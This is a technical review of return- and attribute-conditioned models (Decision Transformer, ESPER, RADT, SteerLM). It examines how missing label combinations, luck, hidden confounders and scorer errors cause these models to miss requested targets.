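The result depends heavily on the assumption. In the data, a remaining return of 1 at the second step goes with left, and a remaining return of 0 goes with right. A network that learned to favor left more as the requested return rises, and applied this to the first step, would go left twice and earn 2. The assumption rules this out because the mixture can't draw on other situations. Zhou and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the situations in most generic environments are independent of each other. This seems less reasonable for language models, which apply much of what they learn from one prompt to other prompts.

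But applying the pattern to the first step could also be a mistake. Another of Zhou and colleagues' proofs uses two environments that produce the same training examples. Environment B is the one above. In environment A, the rewards at the first step are swapped, so the reward is 1 for going right and 0 for going left.

| Environment | Episode | Rewards | First training example | Second training example |
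|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left, left | 0, 1 | Return 1, left | Return 1, left |
| A | Right, right | 1, 0 | Return 1, right | Return 0, right |
| B | Left, right | 1, 0 | Return 1, left | Return 0, right |
| B | Right, left | 0, 1 | Return 1, right | Return 1, left |

A model given only the current situation and the remaining return gets identical data from both environments. When someone requests 2, it should go right first in A and left first in B. If it goes left with probability p, it earns an average of p at the first step in B and 1 − p in A, so its average return falls at least half a point short of 2 in at least one of them. Neither a better network nor more episodes of the same kind can fix this. A model given whole histories gets different data from the two environments, because the change in the remaining return reveals each reward.

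Attribute labels omit the same kind of information. Suppose one reply has a funny opening and a dull ending, another has a dull opening and a funny ending, and both score 5 for humour. The labels don't show which half of each reply earned the points, so the model may not infer that joining the funny halves would score 9.

Zhou and colleagues create the missing examples. They train one model to predict how the environment responds and another to imitate the behaviour policy, then use both to simulate new episodes. They keep the episodes whose predicted return is higher than any in the data and train the return-conditioned model on these. With text, developers can create missing examples without predicting an environment. They can sample many replies, have the scorer label them, and keep those with missing values or combinations, as long as the model sometimes produces such replies by chance.

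### How many combinations are missing

Dong and colleagues used roughly 398,000 conversations for SteerLM, enough to cover at most about 4% of the ten million possible label strings. The true share is probably much lower, because attributes such as violence are 0 in most conversations and many strings repeat.

A coarser scale doesn't help much. In *HelpSteer*, Wang and colleagues used nine labels with five levels each, which gives 5⁹, or about two million, possible strings. They also fine-tuned on Open Assistant alone, which had 48,800 conversations in SteerLM's version, enough to cover at most 2.5% of the strings. More attributes make the problem worse. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) points out that covering every combination of 40 yes-or-no attributes would require over a trillion samples.

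These counts overstate the practical problem because many strings describe replies that nobody would want or that can't exist, such as one with top quality and no helpfulness. But the counts also don't account for the need for a string to occur with the right kind of prompt, which makes the problem larger.

When Dong and colleagues compared SteerLM with other chatbots, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0. This tests one combination of values out of ten million, so good benchmark results don't show that the others work.

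### When new combinations can be expected to work

Nobody would need ten million examples if each attribute had its own separate effect on the text. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, make this precise. They assume that the probability of an output x, given attribute values z₁ to zₘ, has the form

P(x | z₁, …, zₘ) ∝ exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ))

Each attribute contributes its own term E, called an energy, which depends on no other attribute. Because the terms add inside the exponential, their effects on the relative probabilities of outputs multiply.

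For instance, suppose replies x and y are equally likely when humour and verbosity are both low. Raising only humour makes x twice as likely as y, and raising only verbosity makes it three times as likely. If both are high, x must be 2 × 3 = 6 times as likely as y. The ratios for the first three combinations therefore determine the ratio for the fourth, even if that combination never occurs in the data.

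Mahajan and colleagues prove that if the true distribution and the model both have this form and agree on every combination in the data, they also agree on every combination in the data's *discrete affine hull*. Each combination corresponds to a list of zeros and ones that marks which value each attribute has. A new combination is in the hull if its list is a weighted sum of the lists in the data, with weights that add up to 1. In the example, the weights are +1 for high humour alone, +1 for high verbosity alone and −1 for both low. The theorem is sharp, so the data don't determine any combination outside the hull.

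Under this assumption, SteerLM's ten million combinations would follow from 64: one baseline and the 63 combinations that change a single attribute from it. Not every set of 64 would be enough. If every reply with helpfulness from 0 to 2 also has correctness from 0 to 2, and every reply with helpfulness 3 or 4 has correctness 3 or 4, the data can't separate the effects of the two attributes. The response to the novelist who wants a helpful-sounding wrong answer is then undetermined. Adding one combination that pairs a low score on one attribute with a high score on the other would determine it, if the data include all the combinations within each group.

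Another problem with applying the theorem to SteerLM is that the proof requires every output to have some probability under every combination. SteerLM's scorer always gives the same text the same labels, so a text that scores the missing combination has zero probability under all the others and never appears in the data. The data therefore can't be used to estimate the energies for the texts the user wants. This consistency protects SteerLM from luck, but it also removes the overlap between combinations that the theorem relies on. Applying the theorem then requires a further assumption, that the model can recognise what makes texts funny or helpful and apply this to texts unlike any in the fine-tuning data.

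Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce a model in which attributes have separate effects. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, to draw handwritten digits in requested colours. When the training data contained every combination of digit and colour, 99.98% of the images matched the request. When some combinations were missing but every digit and colour still appeared, only 33.14% matched.

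Gaudi and colleagues also tried learning the effects of digit and colour separately and then adding them. This did worse, at 7.40% when combinations were missing. Its score also fell from 98.15% to 86.10% when all the combinations were present but some were rarer than others. If most training images of a 4 are green, a model asked only for a 4 learns to draw green ones, and this interferes when someone also asks for pink. To counter this, Gaudi and colleagues add a penalty during training whenever the model's attributes depend on each other. This made the requested combinations much more reliable, but it's only appropriate if the attributes are independent, which is doubtful for helpfulness and correctness.

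*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image models on parts of a full grid of value combinations, with every individual value appearing somewhere in training. The number of distinct combinations mattered more than the total number of images. If this carries over to text, a developer with money for 10,000 more labelled replies should spend it on unusual label strings rather than more examples of common ones.

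*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) identifies a more specific condition. Bradley asked diffusion models to draw more objects than any training image contained. The models that succeeded worked *locally*, meaning roughly that how they drew one part of an image depended only on nearby parts and on the instructions for that area. Drawing an extra object is then the same task repeated somewhere else. Forcing a failing model to work locally enabled it to draw the extra objects, which is good evidence that locality was the cause. Bradley's theory also covers attributes such as style and content, which affect different features of an image instead of different places. A text model might combine tone and topic in this way, but humour and helpfulness often depend on the same sentences, so they may not combine as easily.

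### When new values can be expected to work

None of this helps with an individual value that never occurs in the training data. In Mahajan and colleagues' formula, humour 7 has its own energy term, unrelated to the terms for 6 and 8, so it can't be inferred from the other values. Predicting the response to 7 requires assuming that the output changes regularly as the value rises.

In *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) work out what follows from a strong version of this assumption. They assume that realistic outputs vary in only d independent ways, even if each consists of many more numbers, and that the reward rises linearly along one direction. A model can then learn this direction from ordinary examples and follow it to higher rewards. One part of the gap between the requested and achieved reward grows in proportion to the request until the request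 reaches about d. Beyond that, where the data are very sparse, it grows with the square of the request.

In their simulation, the achieved reward followed the requested one closely at first, then fell as the request kept rising. The model had begun producing outputs unlike any realistic data, and these scored badly. They saw a similar trade-off with the image generator Stable Diffusion and a scorer that gave colourful scenes higher scores. Higher requests produced more colourful but lower-quality images.

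*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) derives a related bound without first fitting a separate model of the reward. This bound also depends on how far the requested outputs are from the training data. Both bounds limit only how far the average reward falls below the request, so overshooting counts as success. That makes sense for a reward, but not for a user who wants toxicity at exactly 3.

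Developers can also build the relation between values into the model. Ding and colleagues train one network to predict the behaviour policy's actions and another to predict how likely each return is after each action. They then combine the two with Bayes' rule instead of feeding in the return. The probabilities of the returns after an action must add up to 1, so an episode with a low return is also evidence that its actions are less likely to earn a high one, and the model can learn about rare returns from common ones.

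This still doesn't settle what to do when the second network predicts that the requested return is impossible after every action. Ding and colleagues avoid such requests by asking at each step for the highest return that the model estimates the agent will reach or exceed with at least some chosen probability. This also helps when a bad move makes the original target unreachable mid-episode. Lowering the target is fine for an agent that only has to earn as much as possible, but a chatbot that did this would need to tell the user that it had changed the setting.

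## How hidden causes and scoring errors mislead a conditioned model

Even when the training data cover a request well and nothing depends on luck, a model can miss the requested value because something outside the text affected both what people wrote and the score their writing received. For example, a clerk who has checked the timetable writes that the last train leaves at 23:10, and the reply gets full marks for correctness. A model trained on many such replies learns that firm answers score well, but it doesn't learn to check the timetable.

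### Observing a value and setting it

The clerk's reply and its label have a common cause, which we can draw with three arrows:

- the timetable → the reply
- the timetable → the label
- the reply → the label

The timetable is a *confounder*, a hidden cause that affects both the reply and its label. When a model without the timetable writes the reply, the reply no longer depends on the real departure time, but the label still does. A reply that always scored well when clerks wrote it can therefore score badly when the model writes it.

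Causal inference distinguishes two probabilities. P(label | reply) is how often the reply had that label in the data. P(label | do(reply)) is how often the reply would get that label if somebody wrote it regardless of the facts. Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning learns from P(label | reply), but the user needs P(label | do(reply)). The two differ when the label is correctness, because correctness depends on facts outside the text, but they are the same when the label is length.

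Labelling each reply with its average score corrects for luck, which acts after the reply is written, but not for a confounder, which acts before. The clerks' firm answers were always right, so averaging still gives them full marks.

The same distinction applies to the request itself. Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, selected Yelp reviews so that 90% of the restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of the others were negative. Suppose half of all the reviews are about restaurants. A model asked for a positive review then writes about a restaurant 90% of the time, although the user only asked for a positive tone. The model computes

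P(text | positive) = Σ P(text | positive, subject) × P(subject | positive)

where the sum runs over subjects. To change the tone and leave the subject alone, it should use each subject's ordinary frequency:

P(text | do(positive)) = Σ P(text | positive, subject) × P(subject)

This is called back-door adjustment, and here it gives restaurants half the time.

### When the writers knew more than the model

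A model that imitates better-informed experts copies their confidence without having their information. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one of which contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not on the prize's location, learns to open each box half the time. It also learns that opening a box always leads to a prize:

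P(prize | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

Each product multiplies the chance of finding a prize in box 1, given the prize's location, by the probability of that location. The expert's choice of box 1 proved that the prize was there. The model's own choice is a coin flip, so it gives no evidence of the prize's location, but the model treats it as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

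Requesting a value can cause the same mistake. Suppose the prize is worth 9 points in box 1 and 6 points in box 2. In the recordings, 9 points always came with box 1, so a model asked for 9 opens box 1 and finds a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues say this is why conditioning on a goal or a return doesn't work in general.

For a case with text, imagine a company that trains a chatbot on its staff's replies to the question "Did you bill me twice?" Out of every 100 replies, 80 came from staff who looked up the customer's account. Half of these said yes, half said no, and all were right, so they got a 4 for correctness. The other 20 came from staff who couldn't open the account and admitted it, which earned a 2. The training prompts don't include the account. If wrong answers score 0, a perfectly trained model does this:

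| Requested correctness | What the model writes | Score when staff wrote it | Average score when the model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "Yes" or "no", half the time each | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | That it can't tell | 2 | 2 |

At the maximum correctness setting, the customer gets a false answer half the time, while the lower setting always gives a true one. More replies from the same staff wouldn't help, because their firm answers would all be right too. If the question alone determined the answer, as with the capital of a country, the model could learn it from enough data, though it would guess in the same way until then.

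The mistake can also compound over a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. Their expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If a model treats its own picks as the expert's, each pick multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best by 6 (0.6 ÷ 0.1). A loss only divides those odds by 3, so picking a machine and losing still doubles them. In one of three runs, the model chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Only one run settled on the best machine. When the model learned only from the payouts, all three runs did.

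*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen in text. A language model that can't identify who wrote a research paper might output "Maxwell" as a guess. The name then becomes part of the model's input. In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

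Douglas and colleagues tested a possible fix on a padlock game with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five varied. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code, so the model learned to predict success after setting the last switches, even though it could only guess them. They then retrained the model on its own games, with the failures marked. The gap between the predicted and true chance of success, measured by KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. However, the share of games it solved barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining couldn't supply the code.

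Retraining the billing chatbot would have a similar effect. Half of its firm answers would now score 0, but a request for 4 would still produce firm answers, because nothing else ever scores 4. The hidden cause would now amount to chance, though, and labeling answers with their average score can correct for chance. Both firm answers would be labeled 2, leaving the model no examples of a 4.

This only works if the scorer can see the accounts. SteerLM's scorer couldn't, because it reads only the prompt and the reply. If it were trained on the staff's ratings, it would give the chatbot's guesses a 4 as well.

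Putting the account in the prompt is simpler. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem becomes negligible when the model's observations reveal the hidden facts. Their other remedy is to let the model act, have an informed expert show what they would have done at each point, and train the model to predict the expert's actions. This teaches the model not to treat its own choices as evidence, but it requires an expert during training. Ortega and colleagues describe learning this from recordings alone as an open problem.

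The hidden cause can also be the writer's skill. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues devised, playing three diamonds always wins, while starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win. A model trained on their games and asked to win therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. When it starts with a diamond, it always plays the other two, but its opening move reflects the weaker players in the data.

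Retraining helps more here because the model isn't missing any facts. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and asked it to win against a random opponent. When it moved first, it averaged 0.71, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it averaged 0.83.

### Labels that move together

Real attribute labels are correlated, so a request for one attribute can change others. Wang and colleagues report how strongly each rating correlates with helpfulness in HelpSteer, and Wang and colleagues do the same for HelpSteer2:

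| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

We can use these figures to estimate how much longer replies get when a user requests high helpfulness. Suppose length rises linearly with helpfulness, and the user requests helpfulness 4 and nothing else. In HelpSteer, a 4 is 1.24 standard deviations above the average, so length should rise by 0.195 × 1.24 = 0.24 standard deviations. That is about 100 characters, or a fifth of the average reply. In HelpSteer2, the same calculation gives about 80 characters, but this is only 5% of the average reply because replies there are three times as long.

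An experiment in the HelpSteer paper is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues left out one label at a time during training and measured the length of the replies. Without the helpfulness label, replies averaged 1,086 characters instead of 1,193. Leaving out the verbosity label was the only change that shortened them more. But leaving out any of the five HelpSteer labels shortened the replies, so part of this drop may be unrelated to helpfulness.

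Whether the extra length is a side effect depends on why length and helpfulness are correlated. If longer replies are more helpful because they contain more detail, the user is getting what they asked for. If careful writers produce replies that are both longer and better, a model might make its replies longer without making them better. Raters might also mistake length for helpfulness. The correlation alone doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

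*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) analysed raters' written reasons for preferring one reply to another and found that only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors and 1.4% sycophantic ones. This is mildly reassuring, but raters may not notice when style sways them.

A user can avoid some of the extra length by also requesting a verbosity value. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues requested 4 for helpfulness but 2 for verbosity, because this gave better replies than setting both to 4. This works only for attributes that have labels. If raters favoured a certain tone or layout that nobody scored, a request for helpfulness can still produce it.

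### When the scorer is wrong

Toxicity scorers can mistake a dialect for toxicity. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, point out that raters may prefer some varieties of a language even when the variety is unrelated to quality. They cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Identity terms can cause the same error. If most comments containing the word "gay" in a scorer's training data are insults, the word alone can raise the toxicity score.

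If a scorer wrongly flags harmless replies in a dialect as toxic more often than other harmless replies, a model asked for low toxicity will also use the dialect less. Suppose 10% of the harmless replies in the model's training data are in the dialect, and the scorer wrongly flags 20% of them but only 10% of the others. A model asked for toxicity 0 then uses the dialect in 9% of its harmless replies. If the scorer flagged 60% of the dialect replies, the share would fall to under 5%.

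Methods that push a model towards ever higher scores can amplify such errors much more. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer to recognise valid sudoku grids, using a million examples. They deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The scorer was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. When they used reinforcement learning to train a generator against this scorer, about 85% of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid.

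Another generator, which imitated the examples labelled valid, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. Conditioning on a good label also means imitating the examples that have it, so a labelling error should appear in a conditioned model's output about as often as it does among those examples, here one time in a thousand.

This protection weakens for extreme requests, because extreme scores are more likely to contain large errors. Suppose that

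score = true quality + error

where quality and error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, and errors average zero. Among all the replies with a given score,

average quality = mean + ½ × (score − mean)

If the mean is 5 and a user requests 9, the model's replies average only 7 in quality, even with perfect training and unlimited data, because half of the requested excess over the mean is error. If the error comes from how the scorer reads the text, the scorer will still give these replies a 9, so a test with the same scorer would show perfect control.

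In general, the ½ in the formula is replaced by the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences in quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, estimate the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater at 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.44 for verbosity and 0.31 for complexity. If the same figures hold for HelpSteer, where one person rated each reply, a request for complexity 4 would get about 1.44 + 0.31 × 2.56 = 2.2. This is only approximate because the real scale stops at 4 and its ratings aren't exactly normally distributed.

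Reliability is often lower among replies to the same prompt, which are what the model chooses between. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 26% of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings was between prompts. With a reliability of 0.62, quality accounts for 62% of the variation and error for 38%. Removing the differences between prompts leaves 36% for quality and still 38% for error. The assumption that quality and error have equal variances is therefore nearly right for this dataset, and about half of the requested excess over a prompt's average would be error. They also give a more favourable reliability of 0.83, which would reduce the share of error to about a quarter.

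More raters help when their errors are independent. Averaging three raters' scores cuts the error variance to a third, which raises the share of the excess that is real from a half to three-quarters. A trained scorer can also average out errors that can't be predicted from the text, such as noise in the ratings. Neither method removes a bias that the raters share.

Recent scorers also make errors. In HelpSteer2, people's average helpfulness ratings barely differ from prompt to prompt. But when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran six reward models on the same data, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in their scores. If a scorer overrates the replies to a prompt, mediocre replies get the top label, and a user who requests the top value can get one. If it underrates them, the top label may never occur for that prompt, so the request falls outside the data.

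### What it takes to separate the attributes

Developers can balance the data so that the requested attribute is no longer correlated with the others. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) contains instructions for rewriting a text into a wordy and a concise version with the same ideas, or into two versions that differ in confidence. Training on such pairs would show a model examples where length changes but content doesn't. Developers have to know which attributes to balance, and the rewriting must leave everything else unchanged, which is difficult for confidence because "it will rain" and "it may rain" are different claims.

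Reweighting the existing data takes less work. In the Yelp example, each negative restaurant review and each positive review of something else would count five times as much as it does now (0.5 ÷ 0.1), and each review with a common combination would count 0.56 times as much (0.5 ÷ 0.9). This requires knowing the subject of every review and having enough reviews with the rare combinations, since a combination that never occurs can't be given more weight.

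Randomisation doesn't require anyone to identify the confounder. Hu and Li note that if the attribute is assigned at random, observing it and setting it give the same result. The value has to be assigned before the reply is written, because shuffling the labels of finished replies would only teach the model to ignore the labels. Developers could, for example, give each writer a random verbosity value to aim for and train the model on the assigned values. This only works if writers can follow the assignment, and a writer who doesn't know the answer can't follow an instruction to be correct.

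SteerLM's fourth step also generates replies from randomly drawn labels, but it trains on the scorer's labels for those replies rather than the drawn ones, so any link between attributes in the replies or in the scorer returns to the training data. Wang and colleagues also used randomly drawn labels to produce some of the replies in HelpSteer2, which may have contributed to the weaker correlation between helpfulness and verbosity. They attribute the weaker correlation to raters paying less attention to length.

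Finally, developers can model the confounder directly. Hu and Li trained a model to infer a hidden variable for each text, with the help of subject labels for under 2% of the Yelp reviews. To generate a review, the model draws this variable independently of the requested tone. The tone matched the request 96% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary conditioning. Positive reviews still tended to be about restaurants and negative ones about other things, but this pattern held for only 60% of reviews instead of 79%. A figure of 50% would mean no link between tone and subject.

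Most of the improvement in tone came from another part of the method, a classifier that checked the tone during training. Without the parts that target the confounder, the tone was still right 91% of the time, but the link between tone and subject held for 89% of reviews. In a second experiment, on biographies with a requested gender, the full method weakened the link between gender and occupation from 85% to 62%. The text became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 17 to 32.

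Both experiments involved one attribute with two values and one confounder that Hu and Li chose in advance. A chatbot with seven attributes would need a diagram of how the attributes affect each other, which Hu and Li leave to future work.

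## Experiments with agents asked for a target score

It is easy to test whether an agent achieves a requested score, because an experimenter can enter a target, let the agent play, and compare its final score with the target. Chen and colleagues did this with the original Decision Transformer on Atari video games and on simulated robots that learn to run or hop. They tried a wide range of target scores (called returns) on each task and averaged the scores that the agent achieved.

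### How well the Decision Transformer tracked its target

In Pong, and with the robots HalfCheetah and Walker, the achieved return almost equalled the target. The robots' training data made this easier because it showed the model runs at many levels, from bad to decent. The data came from "medium-replay" datasets, which record everything an agent did while it trained up to about a third of an expert's score.

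Chen and colleagues also report that on the Atari game Seaquest, high targets led to higher returns than any training episode had. This is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears. Elsewhere they describe a Seaquest target of 1,450 as about five times the dataset's maximum, which implies a maximum of about 290. But a model that copied the recorded actions without a target averaged 969, and the Decision Transformer averaged 1,129. A model that only copies actions shouldn't average three times the score of the best episode it copied, so these figures are probably in different units. Atari researchers often train on simplified rewards but report the game's own points.

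Requesting a higher return can also make an agent achieve a lower one. Chen and colleagues requested roughly an expert's return for most of the robots, but half of that for HalfCheetah, because the lower target worked better on data with relatively low returns. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* describes this as a general pattern, in which a Decision Transformer performs worse when its target is much too high or too low.

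On other tasks, the target makes little difference. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, 2024) repeated the test with a four-legged robot called Ant and found that the Decision Transformer's return stayed about the same whatever return they requested.

A target can be rare in the data and still work. In a task called Key-to-Door, an agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third. It gets a reward only if it reaches the door with the key, which players who moved at random did 3.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained on these random episodes and requested a success:

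| Training episodes | Successes among them (approximate) | Decision Transformer's success rate | Success rate from copying only the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| 10,000 | 310 | 94.6% | 95.1% |

Coverage is about 3% in both rows, so the improvement comes from having more successes to learn from. The model seems to have learned very little from the failed episodes, since copying only the successes worked equally well.

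Low-scoring episodes were much more useful on Atari, where the model had only 1% of a large dataset. In Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100. A model that copied only the best 10% of the data scored 28.5. The low-scoring episodes may have helped because they still show what the screen looks like and how the ball moves.

### When the score depends on luck

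Most of these tasks involve little chance, so Paster and colleagues built three in which chance matters, to test their theorem that conditioning on a return fails when luck helped produce it.

The first task was the gambling game with one safe move and two losing gambles. In the second, agents played Connect Four against an opponent that had a 20% chance of not playing in the rightmost column. Some training games came from a player who always used that column, and so presumably won only when the opponent failed to block it. The third was a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile.

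The table shows each method's average return at its best target, except for CQL (conservative Q-learning), which doesn't take a target. CQL estimates the long-term value of each action, with deliberately low estimates for actions that the data don't support.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

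The gambling result is close to the −0.17 that the theory predicts for a request of 1, given that the three training runs varied by about 0.24. The Connect Four result is less certain because the Decision Transformer's score is 0.80 in the paper's table, but according to the text the agent never averaged more than 0.2. If no games are drawn, these figures correspond to winning 90% and 60% of games. ESPER does better in either case.

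ESPER is Paster and colleagues' own method for labelling episodes with average returns. It works in three steps.

First, a neural network sorts the training episodes into clusters. It tries to minimise

−β₁ log P(action | situation, cluster) + β₂ log P(next situation | history, action, cluster)

where β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the two terms. The first term favours clusters that reveal how the agent behaved. The second penalises clusters that reveal what the environment will do next. A separate network supplies the second probability and trains to predict the environment as accurately as it can, so the clustering network has to remove any information about luck that this opponent could use. In the gambling game, a cluster of "episodes that took the small gamble" is fine. A cluster of "episodes that won the small gamble" is not, because it reveals the outcome.

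Second, another network learns the average return for each cluster. Third, an ordinary return-conditioned model trains on these averages instead of the original returns.

ESPER also gave users a wider range of control. In the gambling game, they could set its average return anywhere from −5 to 1. In Connect Four, it could win or lose on request, and in 2048 its success rate ranged from about 30% to 80%. Training on all five million steps of the 2048 dataset instead of 5% of them brought ESPER closer to its targets but didn't help the Decision Transformer, as the theory predicts.

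ESPER depends on how well its clustering works. In the gambling game, agents did worse when their clusters still contained information about luck. Paster and colleagues warn that training two networks against each other can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that ESPER may fail where the environment is too hard to predict.

### When good episodes are rare

Brandfonbrener and colleagues removed luck from the environment and varied coverage instead. Their agent is a point that moves around a flat area with a goal in the middle. The training data were 100 random walks of 400 steps each that tended to drift towards the top right. The same kind of walk was then scored under three different rules:

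| Scoring rule | Reward at each step | Result of return conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 in the goal, falling with distance outside it | Good, but behind the best value-based method |
| Sparse | 1 in the goal, 0 elsewhere | Poor |
| Ring of fire | 1 in the goal, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | No positive returns |

A Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler return-conditioned network that receives only the current situation, both failed in the ring of fire. The ring is larger than the goal, so a walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time losing points than gaining them. Few walks, if any, finish with a positive total, although the individual steps show where the goal is. None of the six targets tried for the Decision Transformer, from 0 to 300, fixed the problem.

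The way the data are scored can matter as much as what they contain. Under the dense rule, for example, a walk that gets near the goal has a higher return than one that doesn't, so even mediocre returns indicate which way to go.

In a second experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested stitching. They added a wall and collected two kinds of episode. Some began at the agent's starting point and went up, and others began on the left and went to the goal. An agent could succeed by following the first kind and then switching to the second.

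RvS did this almost as well as the value-based methods, but the Decision Transformer failed completely. The Decision Transformer takes the history into account, and every training episode that began at the starting point continued to the top. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added episodes that went right from the starting point, RvS failed too. They conclude that RvS had succeeded earlier by following the most common behaviour in the data, which happened to lead in a useful direction, and not because of the request.

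But discarding history can make an agent much worse. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Pong, the Decision Transformer scored 106.1 with a history of 50 steps and 2.5 with only the current step. They also tested whether a model that used history could stitch together parts of different examples. They trained it on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points and asked it for short routes. Of the routes it produced, 15.8% combined pieces of different walks. This model also predicted which returns were plausible and gave more weight to high ones, so nobody had to guess a suitable target.

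Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same problems in D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data. In its mazes, where an Ant robot has to reach a goal, value-based methods clearly beat return conditioning. The mazes involve no luck, but the recorded behaviour is erratic and the agent has to stitch together parts of different recorded runs.

Return conditioning did better when the data was scarce but good. With 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand manipulating a pen, the Decision Transformer beat the value-based methods. The value-based methods recovered when the data grew to 5,000 expert episodes.

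The result reported for each method is the best from several settings. For the return-conditioned methods, these settings included different target scores, so a user who can't try several targets would probably do worse.

### When the network gives the target little weight

A model can also miss targets that its training data cover well. Tanaka and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on Ant's medium-replay data, which include a wide range of returns, and tracked the target return minus the rewards earned so far in each episode. This remainder should end near zero, but for every target they tried, it fell in an almost straight line and finished far below zero. The agent kept collecting rewards at the same rate after reaching the target.

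Tanaka and colleagues traced this to the transformer's attention, which combines information from earlier tokens in a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. Each time step has three tokens: the remaining return, the situation and the action. In the first attention layer, most of the weight went to the situations and very little to the returns.

A small weight fits the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that a token has little influence, since a network can amplify a weak signal later. The history may also make the target partly redundant during training. Chen and colleagues suggest that past actions help the model identify which policy produced an episode. If the history already shows that the player is skilled, a high return adds little information about the next action.

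Tanaka and colleagues changed the network so that it couldn't ignore the returns. Their model, RADT, removes them from the main sequence and brings them back in two ways. One component gives every situation and action its own weighted average over the returns alone, so all the weight has to go to returns. The other adjusts the features at each step directly:

new features = (1 + γ) × normalised features + β

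A small network calculates γ and β from the remaining return at that step, so changing the target changes what the rest of the model receives.

To measure the effect, Tanaka and colleagues chose seven evenly spaced targets between roughly the lowest and highest 5% of returns in each dataset. They rescaled these so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest 100, then averaged the gap between the requested and achieved returns:

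| Task | Decision Transformer's average error | RADT's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

For comparison, an agent that ignored the target and always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6. The Decision Transformer's errors for HalfCheetah and Walker on medium-replay data are much smaller, in line with Chen and colleagues' results. Its error on Pong is larger than their description of near-perfect tracking suggests. On Qbert, an Atari game, it scored far outside the requested range.

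RADT reduced the average error by about 45% across twelve robot datasets and by about two-thirds across four Atari games. Tanaka and colleagues also removed each of its two components in turn on the Ant data. The full model's error was 15% of the Decision Transformer's. It rose to 42% without the direct adjustment and to 19% without the other component.

On HalfCheetah's "medium" data, however, RADT did no better than the Decision Transformer, and both did worse than the agent that always scores 50. All these episodes come from one fixed policy, so most of their returns are similar, and several of the evenly spaced targets have few examples near them. Making the network use the target doesn't help much if the data contain too few examples to learn how to reach it.

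*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) also takes the return out of the sequence, but mainly to save computation. The return is a single number, yet it takes up as much of the sequence as a detailed description of the robot's situation. The paper's model, SlimDT, merges the return into that description or into the transformer's output. This shortens the sequence by a third and reduces the computation needed for attention to about four-ninths of the original amount.

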